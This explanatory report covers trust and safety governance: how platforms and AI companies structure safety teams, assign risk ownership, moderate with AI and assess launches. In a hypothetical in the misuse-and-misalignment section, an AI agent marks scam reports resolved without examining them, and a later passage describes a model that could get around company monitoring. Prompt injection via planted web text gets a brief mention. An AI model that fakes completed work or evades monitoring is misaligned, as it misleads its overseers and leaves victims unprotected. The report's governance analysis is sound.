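# Trust and safety risk governance at large platforms and frontier AI companies

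## What trust and safety teams do and what AI changes

Trust and safety is the part of a technology company that writes rules against harmful use of its products and enforces them. Its staff take down fraudulent accounts, look for child abuse material, answer police requests, advise engineers on unreleased features, and deal with users who think the company punished them by mistake. Social media companies run the best-known teams. *Current State of Trust and Safety* (Atlantic Council, 2023) describes the same kind of work at dating apps, games, app stores and ride-hailing services. Companies that build AI systems now employ such teams too.

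AI changes this work in two ways. Companies use it to find and judge violations, a job that people used to do. AI systems also now produce some of the harm, either because a user asks for it or because the system goes wrong.

### Where the name and the job came from

*Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, traces the phrase "trust and safety" to a 1999 press release from the auction site eBay. The release was for a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and escrow (a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods). In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that tried to spot fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among buyers and sellers, and between them and eBay, while "safety" meant keeping users from harm.

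Almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body. Site owners deleted posts by hand and often had no published rules. Social media made that impossible, and the large platforms hired policy writers, reviewers and specialists in particular types of abuse. By June 2025 the field had an international standard, ISO's *The safe framework* (2025), with recommendations for any organisation that runs trust and safety operations on a public-facing digital product.

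Alex Stamos, once Facebook's chief security officer, distinguishes trust and safety from computer security. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook he wrote with Grossman and Pfefferkorn, defines abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build to cause harm". A hacker who breaks a control to extract private records from a database creates a security problem, while a threatening message that the system stores and delivers as designed is a trust and safety problem.

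TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists several kinds of specialists who share the work. Policy staff write the rules. Operations staff run the review queues, train reviewers, manage outside contractors and handle crises. Engineers build the reporting tools and automated detection, data scientists estimate how much prohibited content still gets through, and other teams answer legal requests or study organised abuse. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

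Most people in trust and safety are not content moderators. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) makes this point from interviews with 47 current and former professionals. The interviewees described urgent, ambiguous cases and a heavy sense of responsibility with limited autonomy, and they often felt that other departments saw them as a cost or as people who block launches. The sample leans towards managers and directors in North America, so the findings reflect their experience more than that of the people who review content.

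### One scam report, from signal to appeal

In an ordinary case mentioned by Notebookcheck, a technology news site relaying a Reuters investigation of Meta, someone hacked an Air Force recruiter's account, and a colleague apparently lost $28,000 in a cryptocurrency fraud run through it. Suppose a second colleague receives the same pitch and reports the account. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the general process outlined below. Ofcom based it on two years of discussions with six companies, including Meta, Google and Reddit. It is a simplified picture, and companies may not follow it exactly.

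Platforms usually have chances to catch bad material before a user reports it. Software blocks copies of items already in a database of forbidden content, and classifiers, programs that score content for a likely rule violation, flag suspicious items. A freshly written message from a real person's account can slip past both, so a user's report may be the platform's first signal. Automated systems catch a far larger share of violations in paid advertising. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Nearly 13 million were reported first, and the total covers only the ads Meta found. AI may also receive the reports themselves, as with Meta's AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported accepts reports of scams and impersonation.

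The next step is triage, which sorts cases by urgency and seriousness. Reports arrive faster than people can read them, so software orders the queue. It can favour items that many people will see, those where the suspected harm is grave, or those most likely to be violations. The choice matters to the recruiter's colleagues because a private message to a handful of people ranks low on reach, and it ranks high on gravity only if the company learns that somebody is about to send money. The company may also assign a severity level at this point, which determines who must respond and how fast. The account often stays up in the meantime, because removing every account after a first report would punish many innocent users.

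Platforms can fail to act on valid user reports. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, which also draws on the Reuters investigation, Meta found about 100,000 valid user reports in 2023 and had "ignored or incorrectly rejected 96% of them". Notebookcheck gives the 100,000 as a weekly figure. A Meta spokesman said the leaked documents presented a selective view of the company's approach.

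If the case stays open, an investigator examines the account behind the message. A login from a new country, a changed password or the same payment address in other chats would suggest that the account was stolen, perhaps by an organised group. Threat intelligence staff, who study who abuses a product and how, can then work on the whole network. Meta says it took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East in 2025, which it could hardly have done by reviewing items one at a time.

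Someone now has to decide what to do with the recruiter's account. Companies publish a short version of each rule for users, and some give reviewers a longer internal one with definitions, exceptions and examples. The recruiter did nothing wrong, because a hijacker used the account to run the scam, so applying "ban accounts that commit fraud" literally gives the wrong answer. If the guidelines don't cover hijacked accounts, the reviewer needs a stated rule for escalation, which means passing the case to people with more authority or expertise.

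The sensible action here is to delete the messages, lock the account, return it to its owner and warn the recipients. In other cases a company might reduce a post's visibility, add a warning label or ban the user. It may also contact the police without being asked. OpenAI had to decide whether to do this about a user who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Appeals exist because any of these steps can fail, but they have failed badly for hijacked accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells New York Times reporting on Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Hackers seized Rodney's accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney submitted identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, all without success until the newspaper stepped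 in. Meta also removed the accounts of Camille Hanson's English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers, under its fraud rules. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later, stating, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

### When AI does the reviewing

Meta replied that its older tools, not the new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. That may well be right, and it matters for judging the broad move to more advanced AI enforcement that Meta announced in March 2026. Meta reports that in its internal tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that public descriptions of the tests leave out what counted as a mistake and which languages were covered. Employees who spoke anonymously to The Guardian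 in November 2026 described teams cut by half or more and said the automated systems misread context, especially outside English.

Both accounts can be true. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the reduction in total mistakes disappears once the system makes about 15% more decisions than people did, and automation is attractive because it can make many more. Some outside counts point towards more disputed removals. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, logged 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 article, attributes all of them to Meta, but Infobae's breakdown attributes 514 to Meta, compared with 210 in all of 2025. One organisation's records cannot establish that the removals were wrong or that AI caused them. The appeals data are more informative. Only 98 of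 the 296 cases with a reported appeal had a documented response.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reserves "the final decision on appeals of account disablement" for people. The announcement by Meta (2026) is looser, promising that people will "play a key role" in such appeals. That difference matters a great deal to someone in Hanson's position. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended human review of difficult appeals.

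### Three settings

So far the harm came from one user and reached another. That changes with the product.

| Setting | Who creates the harmful output | Who sees it | Who can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that hosts users' posts | Another user | Everyone the post reaches; in a private chat, the recipient | Any viewer, and outside groups |
| Platform that adds AI features | A user working with the company's tool, or the company's model alone | The person who used the feature, and a wider audience if that person posts the result | Viewers, who may not know that a model made it |
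| AI assistant or agent | The company's model, on request or unprompted | Usually one user; with an agent, also the owners of systems it acts on | The user, who may want the harm; outsiders, if they can trace it |

A company can remain in the hosting setting even when the material it handles is made with AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake sexual images of real people. Other firms built the apps, and Meta had the familiar task of finding and removing bad ads.

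Adding AI features blurs responsibility. When a platform's own writing tool drafts a scam advert at an advertiser's request, both the advertiser and the company's model have helped produce it. If a viewer reports the advert, the report goes to the people who review adverts. They can delete it, but whoever runs the model is responsible for the fault that let the tool write it.

AI assistants lack the audience that hosting platforms rely on to report abuse. A user who asks for help with a fraud will not report the conversation, and the victim never sees it. The company has to find such cases itself by scanning conversations that users regard as private. Agents, which act on websites and software instead of only answering, also affect people who never signed up for the product. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its shop, objecting that Muse did not identify itself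 while browsing and warning of privacy and security risks, which Meta disputes. Amazon could detect the agent and had enough influence to make Meta negotiate, but a small shop would need a working complaints channel.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a forbidden purpose. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Because people did this deliberately for their own ends, trust and safety teams can respond as they usually do, by identifying the attackers, blocking them and closing the route they used.

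Misalignment is behaviour by the AI system itself that departs from what its developers or users intended. Suppose a company tells an agent to clear a backlog of scam reports, and the agent marks them all as resolved without examining any. No one asked for that or broke a rule, so there is no account to ban. Fixing the problem means changing the model's training, instructions or permissions, and the staff who can do that usually do not work on the review queue. The backlog figures would not reveal the problem, because they would show every report as resolved.

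A single incident can involve both an attacker and a model failure. For example, a third party may plant text on a web page that diverts an agent from its user's instructions, and the company then has to pursue the attacker and fix the model. A team that classifies the incident too early as one or the other may address only one of them.

### One weakness, many products

Platform-wide risk means that a single fault appears at the same time in products that different teams run, usually because the products share a model. Suppose a certain phrasing makes a company's model write convincing messages in the name of a bank. In search, the AI answer gives a fraudster's phone number as the bank's. In advertising, the copywriting tool drafts the fake bank's advert. In messaging, the assistant translates the pitch into a dozen languages. In developer products, a chatbot that an outside firm built on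 the model also impersonates the bank, under the firm's own brand. Each team sees a few odd cases, too few to raise concern, and fixes them with a filter in its own product, which leaves the fault in the model.

*Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that Meta used Google's Gemini for most of its content review and customer support, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. When one model does both jobs, it may misread a phrase when it deletes a post and misread it again when the author complains. Two human reviewers are less likely to repeat an error this way, because different people tend to make different mistakes.

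Small faults can do a lot of harm at large scale. Meta says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram, which amounts to hundreds of billions of items a quarter. On 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Fixing a shared AI model also affects everyone who uses it, so a change that stops fake bank messages may also stop a real bank's customer-service bot from working.

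### Who must know, and who may decide

In the bank example, on the day the search team notices the problem, somebody has to tell the advertising, messaging and developer teams, and the people who maintain the model. Somebody also needs the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to restrict the model in all four products, even where managers would rather wait. The response needs a time limit because fraudsters share working methods quickly. A named person has to answer for the result to the board, to regulators and to the people who lost money. Whether one central team or several dispersed ones should hold these duties is a separate choice.

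Stamos's account of Facebook in 2017 shows how the first of these can go wrong with no AI involved. His team had spent six months investigating Russian accounts that posed as Americans around the 2016 election. The board's audit committee first heard of the investigation on 7 September, hours before the company told the public. That evening one director, Erskine Bowles, berated Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg over the delay. The next morning, Stamos writes, Sandberg angrily criticized him for not preparing her for what the committee would hear.

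## Deciding where the function sits and who owns each risk

Where a company places trust and safety on its organisation chart affects how early the staff hear about a new product and how often they lose an argument with the people who want to launch it. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, in *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, describes a young field with no standard arrangement. Most large technology companies have a central team, though some that run several very large services use a hybrid structure.

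### A central team or staff in every business unit

A central team owns the rules and their enforcement across the whole company, so users face the same rules in every product. The team also advises product teams while they are still designing. One person answers for the results and may join the meetings where executives decide on new services.

The usual failure of a central trust and safety team is isolation. Departments that resent the team stop inviting it to discussions of new products. *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, which Maxim, Parecki and Cornett based on their experience at Zoom, gives an invented example. A product team announces that customers will be able to post reviews from next week. Abusive reviews arrive at once, but staff have no tool for removing them and no written rule for deciding which ones to remove. One way to check a company for this problem is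 to ask when trust and safety staff first heard about its last five features. If they usually heard at the launch announcement, the team is isolated, even if the organisation chart shows it as central.

In a dispersed arrangement, trust and safety staff sit inside each business unit and report to its head. They know the product well and hear about plans early. But each unit may build its own reporting form and train its own reviewers, and units may reach opposite decisions about the same behaviour. The staff also depend on a manager whose targets may all concern growth. The effect of this dependence is hard to spot because staff who give way to their own boss leave no dispute on record, so a unit whose safety staff have not delayed or changed any launch in a year deserves a closer look.

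Shared AI models make the dispersed arrangement riskier. In the fake-bank case described earlier, no unit head would be responsible for fixing the model. A hybrid can help if specialists sit with the product teams while a central head decides their pay and promotion.

A central team then has to divide its work, and the association describes three ways to do this. Some companies form sub-teams by job, such as policy, engineering and operations. This lets people with the same skills learn from one another, but a fraud ring involves all of these jobs, so nobody below the head of the team owns it. The sign of this problem is that every sub-team meets its targets while losses to fraud keep rising.

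Other companies form a sub-team for each service. Staff learn their service in depth but can miss abusers who move between services. Two investigators may follow the same group and only find out by accident.

A company can also divide the work by type of abuse, with separate sub-teams for spam, child safety, copyright and violent extremism, and one policy team writing rules for all of them. This builds expertise but works badly for cases that belong to two types, such as a criminal threatening to publish a teenager's intimate pictures unless the teenager pays. Child safety staff and fraud staff can each reasonably assume the other is handling the case, so the cases to watch are those transferred between teams more than once.

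### The head's reporting line

The head of a central team most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the general counsel. According to the association, reporting to the chief executive signals that safety is a priority. A head who reports to the chief operating officer works closely with the business, but safety may lose out when it conflicts with revenue. A head who reports to the general counsel may concentrate on legal compliance and have little influence over new products. These tendencies are based on practitioners' reports rather than a comparison of companies.

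The signs of trouble depend on whom the function reports to. Under a chief executive, hard cases can pile up waiting for one busy person, and decisions start to follow the news. Under an operations chief, exceptions to safety rules cluster near the end of a quarter. Under a general counsel, harmful features are approved because they are lawful. In every case, the head of the function needs a route to the board that bypasses the executive whose decision is in question, so that the board gets early warning. Facebook's audit committee had no such warning in 2017.

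The chart also leaves out some influence. Metwally (2022), in *The Governors' Advisors*, draws on time as a policy manager at YouTube, where senior executives were the "foreground deciders" and internal experts only advised. The experts still had power, because they chose which proposals went up for approval and how narrowly to define a term such as "terrorism". Yet when Metwally's team made unpopular decisions, no one outside called for its members to be held accountable. This is one insider's view, but it gives a reason to record who drafted a recommendation as well as who signed it.

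### How Zoom built its team

Before the pandemic, one customer support specialist at Zoom handled most abuse reports, and a support manager helped with the harder ones. Then schools and churches moved their meetings online, and strangers began breaking in with hateful or illegal material. Staff handled reports from an email account, roughly in order of arrival. Maxim and colleagues recall that this favoured old cases and insistent people over serious cases.

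Zoom froze new features for 90 days, and in May 2020 it made trust and safety a standalone team under an experienced lawyer. Many early recruits came from elsewhere in the company, including marketing and customer support, and over half of the first members had never worked in trust and safety. Two years later the core team had 27 people and worked with about 35 specialists in other departments.

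Zoom mixed several structures. Ten of the 27 staff answered user reports. Other sub-teams handled particular jobs, such as investigations and quality assurance, and one handled a single type of abuse, fraud. Most of the trust and safety engineers worked only on trust and safety but reported to the engineering department. That probably kept them close to Zoom's other engineers, but it meant the head of trust and safety did not manage the people who built the team's tools.

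The team sat inside Compliance, whose chief reported to the chief operating officer. Maxim and colleagues do not present this as a model. They suspect that teams tend to sit, at least at first, wherever the first people to do the work already were. They advise looking for a boss who understands the work or will leave the team room to do it.

Leaving decisions to a single "decider" makes a company look arbitrary, and that person gets the summons when a government wants an explanation. At Zoom, hard cases went from reviewers to analysts, then to the team's leaders, and finally to a panel of eight employees from across the company. Senior leaders nominated the panel's members for one-year terms. The executives had first voted on a series of invented events, including one that tested the rule on profanity, so that they understood the decisions they were delegating.

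This account comes from people who built the team, and they credit much of the recovery to better tools, especially a dashboard that put the most serious reports first. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether Compliance was the right place for the team, but it suggests that formal independence in May 2020 would have achieved little without engineers to build those tools.

### Standards for assigning responsibility

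The industry's own model comes from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which nine companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, formed in February 2021 (Axios, *Tech giants list principles for handling harmful content*, 2021). The partnership's best practices framework has five commitments: considering risks during product development, having an explainable process for making rules, enforcing those rules, improving the process, and reporting to the public. David Sullivan, the partnership's director, told Tews in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (2026) that about 35 example practices now sit under these commitments. Companies may fulfil the commitments in other ways.

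The partnership also wrote the text of ISO/IEC 25389, the ISO standard mentioned earlier. It has three levels of assessment, and the recommended one depends on the organisation's size and the product's impact. The standard is meant for internal use. It is not a management system standard, unlike ISO 27001, the information security standard against which auditors certify companies, so a customer or regulator cannot treat adoption as a certificate.

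The framework is weakest on ownership. One of its example practices makes a team or manager accountable for integrating trust and safety feedback into a product. That is a smaller duty than being accountable for the harm the product does, because a manager could fulfill it by reading all the feedback and rejecting most of it with reasons.

Auditors use another model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the "three lines". Managers who run an activity own its risks, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge those managers, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. Trust and safety often spans the first two lines, because the same team runs the review queue and challenges product teams over their launches. A company can deal with this overlap by assigning each risk in writing. For example, the head of messaging would own the harm that messaging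 causes, the head of trust and safety would own the quality of the reviews, and compliance staff would check both.

European law requires that checking role at the biggest services. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reprints, covers very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority, enough resources and access to the company's management body. Under *DSA Recital 99*, the head of compliance should report directly to management, including about breaches of the act. The company cannot remove that person without the management body's approval.

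Zoom's arrangement would probably not satisfy Article 41 at a platform of that size, because Compliance would be checking its own enforcement work. Article 41 also does not settle who can stop a product. Compliance officers monitor and advise, and the company decides who can refuse a launch.

### Who advises, decides and overrules at AI companies

OpenAI divides the work between two groups. Its platform safety teams do roughly what trust and safety teams do at a social media company. They write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violators, and pass what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development (OpenAI, 2025). The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses the most dangerous capabilities before a launch.

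An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the group's powers. "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. For each covered launch, the group can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger ones. Leadership then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI made that committee independent in September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

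The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group. The chief executive's commercial reasons to launch support this change, but leaving the final decision to one person makes it clear who is accountable. A veto might also have less effect than it seems to while leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time.

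The board committee is the stronger check. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had asked for more data many other times. The campaign calls this evidence limited, but it is still evidence of a body outside management slowing a release, which the advisory group cannot do unless leadership agrees.

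These arrangements are designed for catastrophes. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, has a lower threshold that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell far below both thresholds. Neither document specifies who decides what to do about an individual dangerous user.

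Responsibility for some risks has also shifted. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk but says that monitoring after release may be the best way to handle it. So in practice, much of the work falls to the people who investigate accounts.

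OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The section on responsibility assigns duties to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, overseen by its own board, is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. For details of launch decisions, readers have to go back to the appendix with the advisory group's rules.

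The procedure for changing the framework is an example of a process that lists its participants without stating who approves changes, even though the section's heading refers to an "approval process". The advisory group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may all propose updates. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes go "for oversight" to the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board.

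Reorganisation can make such a list outdated within months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given biological risk and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. A company spokesperson denied this, saying the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, the work now has separate leaders by subject.

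That resembles a trust and safety team divided by type of abuse, and it has the same weakness with cases that involve more than one category. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes one such case, in which a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get around the company's monitoring and so damage its ability to track every other risk. Someone has to own that combined risk. If Jain does, responsibility is clear, but one person has a great deal to manage. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the advisory group's powers may change.

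Anthropic has divided these powers differently. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer both had to approve deploying a more dangerous model. They then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. An officer whose consent the chief executive needs has more power than an adviser. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute criticises for weakening the company's commitments to pause.

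Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, the job of approving response plans. Meta's framework from the same month left a leadership team to decide whether to release a model, test it further or add safeguards. Such groups can make good decisions, but outsiders cannot tell from either arrangement which person is accountable for them.

A model also needs an owner before it becomes a product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different protections. A product manager covers only external deployment, so somebody in research has to own what a model does while staff are still testing it.

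### An ownership table for one image generator

Suppose a company builds one image generator and puts it into three products. In search, where it illustrates answers, it produces a realistic picture of a flood that never happened. In advertising, a customer uses it to show a well-known doctor endorsing a fake cure. In messaging, a pupil uses it to make a sexual image of a classmate. The table gives each risk one accountable owner, the person who answers for the result and has the staff and budget to change it. The owner must ask anyone listed as "consulted" before deciding and record their answer, but does not need their agreement.

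| Risk | Accountable owner | Consulted | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator as a whole, including faults in the model | Vice president for the image generator | Trust and safety, legal, security, the three product heads | The vice president or the head of trust and safety, in all three products at once |
| False news pictures in search | Head of search | Policy staff for news and elections, the model team | Head of search, for search only |
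| Fake endorsements in adverts | Head of advertising | Fraud investigators, legal | Head of advertising, for adverts only |
| Sexual images of real people in messaging | Head of messaging | Child safety specialists, legal, staff who deal with the police | Head of messaging, for messaging only |

The vice president owns the shared risk because that person controls the engineers who can repair the model. The head of trust and safety does not own the risk but can still turn the generator off everywhere, since the vice president has reasons to wait for better evidence. This could lead to needless shutdowns, because trust and safety does not bear the lost revenue. One remedy is to have the chief executive decide whether to turn the generator back on, and sign the decision, if the two still disagree after 24 hours. Each person in the last column also needs a deputy who can act at night, and a control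 they can use without asking another department.

The company should also say who rates the risks. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Policy Models*, policy staff usually advise product teams and set a risk level based on factors such as how likely and severe a harm is and how many people it could reach. At some companies the legal department or another safety team sets the level. If the table does not show which team is responsible, two teams may rate the same feature differently, and the product head can pick the lower rating.

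A company could instead name an "image safety working group" in place of the vice president and list every team, including messaging, as consulted. On a Friday afternoon, a school reports that pupils are making fake nude pictures of each other. Messaging staff ask the model team, who say the quickest fix is a filter. Trust and safety engineers own the filter, and they ask policy staff whether a cartoon version of a real pupil should count. Policy staff ask the lawyers, who reply on Tuesday. Everyone has answered promptly and sensibly, and a later review would find their advice well documented, but nobody has made a decision and the generator has been making the pictures all weekend.

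Maxim and colleagues write that when hard cases have no clear process, sometimes everyone with an opinion tries to take part. At other times nobody wants the decision, so it falls to "a single lonely person (and potential future scapegoat)". An owner named only after the harm has happened gets blamed for a period when they had no authority to act.

The advice to spread decisions among several people is compatible with having a single accountable owner. A panel can decide whether the cartoon breaks the rules, while the vice president is accountable for whether the panel meets in time and whether the generator stays on while the panel deliberates. A manager can test this on an ordinary day by asking someone in each of the three product teams who could switch the generator off everywhere that night. If they give different names, or name a committee, the table needs more work.

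## Assessing risk before a product or model is launched

A pre-launch review is usually the first time an owner has to use the authority the company formally gave them. The people who built a feature describe it, staff from other departments work out how it could hurt someone, and a named person decides whether to launch it. TSPA lists trust and safety, engineering, research, legal and public policy staff among the contributors. Companies may also review a feature during an election or a war, when it can become dangerous even if nobody has changed it.

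### The steps of a review

A hypothetical messaging app feature learns a user's voice from a short recording, then reads the user's typed messages aloud to the recipient in that voice.

The product team starts by describing the feature in enough detail for an outsider to see how to misuse it. "Personalised voice messages", for example, is accurate but too vague. The description also needs to say whose voice the app will accept, whether the recipient can save the audio and play it elsewhere, whether children can use it, and which countries get it first.

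Next the reviewers list the people the feature could hurt, including many who don't use it. A fraudster could copy a teenager's voice from a public video and send the parents an urgent plea for money, though the teenager may never have installed the app. A bank that recognises customers by their voice on the phone could give a fraudster access to someone's account. TSPA points out that private messaging and access by children make a feature riskier, and that a product built for one country can cause new problems in another. Fraud investigators will know which of these schemes criminals already run. A red team, meaning insiders and outside experts who try to abuse the feature before launch, can find out whether the schemes would work here.

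The reviewers then estimate how severe each harm would be, how likely it is, how many people it would reach and how often it would recur. Severity and likelihood often differ. Spam, for example, is very common but rarely does serious damage. Each estimate needs a note of its source, because people can later mistake a guess entered as 0.01% for a measurement.

Each safeguard should address a particular harm on the list. The app could ask the speaker to read out a random sentence live, so that a clip copied from a video would not work. It could also announce at the start of each message that a computer made the voice. The reviewers test these measures and estimate the risk again, and they may find that fraudsters can trim off the announcement.

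Residual risk is the harm that remains despite the safeguards. For example, having people read a sentence live does not protect someone whose abusive partner forces them to read it. The record should include this risk and list the events that would reopen the review, such as ten confirmed frauds in a month or a launch in another country.

The head of messaging signs, because the ownership table above makes that person responsible for harm in messaging. Trust and safety staff record their view on the same page, even if they advised against launching. The signer has to accept the residual risk explicitly, since only confirming that a review took place commits nobody to anything. TSPA suggests tracking the share of launches that went through a safety assessment and the share of recommended safeguards that were in the product at launch. The second figure is more informative, because a company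 can review every launch without building any of the safeguards.

### Two features with the same score

A company with hundreds of launches needs a way to rank them by risk. A common shortcut is to multiply each launch's reach by the chance of harm, which gives the expected number of people harmed, and then by a weight for severity, which gives a score. Here are two invented features.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
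|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50 million | 1 million |
| Chance of harm per person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected number harmed | 5,000 | 1 |
| Severity weight | 1 (minor harm) | 5,000 (death) |
| Score | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Equal scores don't justify equal treatment here, because the company doesn't know both rates equally well and can't repair both harms. Without those two differences, equal treatment would be right, and anyone who wanted to be stricter with B could just give death a higher weight.

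In a pilot of A with 100,000 people, the company should see about ten cases, enough to tell whether its estimated rate was roughly right. The same pilot of B would produce no deaths nine times out of ten, so a pilot without deaths is weak evidence that B is safe. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*. Here that is 3 in 100,000, or 30 deaths among a million users. B's score could therefore be 150,000 even if no one died in the pilot.

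The company can fix A within days and compensate the people affected, most of whom will soon forget about it, but it cannot undo a death from B. The score of 5,000 also doesn't show how much the number of deaths could vary. Even if the rate of one in a million is exactly right, there is a 26% chance of two or more deaths. If B becomes popular and reaches 50 million people, the expected number of deaths rises to 50 with no change to the product.

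A severity floor deals with this by setting a rule in advance that no score can approve a feature with a credible route to death, serious injury or the sexual abuse of a child. Such a feature goes to a more senior person, who needs to see that the safeguards work against that specific route. Feature A can launch to part of its audience while engineers fix the fault, but Feature B has to wait. A pilot cannot measure Feature B's death rate, so the evidence has to come from similar products or from near misses, which are dangerous failures that happen to cause no harm. If there are a hundred near misses for every death, a pilot of 100,000 people should turn up about ten near misses.

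The floor needs a test for "credible", because almost any product could contribute to a death somehow. One workable test is whether a similar product has already caused the harm or the red team has managed to produce it. Without a test, every launch goes to the senior person, who signs them unread. The floor also shouldn't decide by itself whether a product launches. If B were a medical assistant that prevented ten deaths for each one it caused, refusing to launch it would lead to more deaths, and the senior person would have to weigh that.

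### Assessments required by law

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires the largest platforms in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their whole service. These risks can come from the service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. Companies must assess them at least once a year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, taking severity and probability into account. Article 35 then requires companies to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards, and to consider how those safeguards affect freedom of expression.

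Companies publish the yearly reports and the additional ones they write for new functions. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work with the European Commission, reviews them each year. Its July 2026 report covers 23 platforms and two search engines and names generative AI as a factor that can worsen risks to children. The Board describes what companies do about risks but does not endorse any of their measures as good practice, and it cautions against reading the report as compliance guidance. The report also does not specify how thorough an assessment must be.

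Britain's Online Safety Act applies more widely, covering search services and services where users share content, including small ones. Each must assess the risk of illegal content, and also the risks to children if children are likely to use it. It must reassess when making any significant change to its design or operation. That is a lower threshold than the EU's "critical impact", so a new button may well need a fresh assessment in Britain but not in the EU.

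Generative AI now appears throughout the published EU risk reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) compares the latest reports with those from 2025, when most companies rated AI as an emerging threat. Google has added risks about people who turn to AI while thinking of suicide, and about unhealthy attachment to chatbots. LinkedIn and Booking.com describe AI-generated fraud, and AliExpress reports that fake reviews have become hard to tell from real ones. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it is unclear what share of its AI-generated videos this covers. Scott and Jahangir's search tool matched only exact words, so they may have missed some passages.

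Much of the criticism concerns how useful the reports are to readers. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one document, 45% shorter by page count, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing and Shein also changed their scoring. If a risk moves from high to medium under a new scale, an outsider can't tell whether users are safer. Ratings can also seem inconsistent with other evidence. AliExpress rated fraud "very low" in a year when its outside auditor found that it had not shown that its measures against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough.

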